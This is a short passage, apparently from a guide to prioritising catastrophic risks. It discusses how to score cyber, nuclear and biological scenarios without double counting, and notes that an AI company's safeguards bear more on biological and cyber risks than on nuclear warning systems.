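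The rating for a cyber entry depends even more on how the entry is defined. Serious cyberattacks are common, so an entry for costly disruption could deserve a 5 for likelihood, but few attacks could kill a million people directly. 80,000 Hours thinks cyberattacks are unlikely to threaten human survival by themselves and that the greater danger is access to other weapons, including nuclear arsenals. An attack that leads to a nuclear launch would already count in the nuclear warning scenario, so the cyber entry should refer to that scenario's number instead of counting the same risk again.

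An organisation's ability to reduce a risk could matter more than a small difference in the scores. An AI company can restrict access to its most capable models, train them to refuse dangerous requests, and monitor for signs of misuse. These safeguards can reduce both biological and cyber risks, but the company has little control over how officers check a missile warning. Even if the biological and nuclear scenarios both scored 5 for severity and 2 for likelihood, the company should probably start with the biological one, while a defence ministry that runs a warning system should probably start with the nuclear one.
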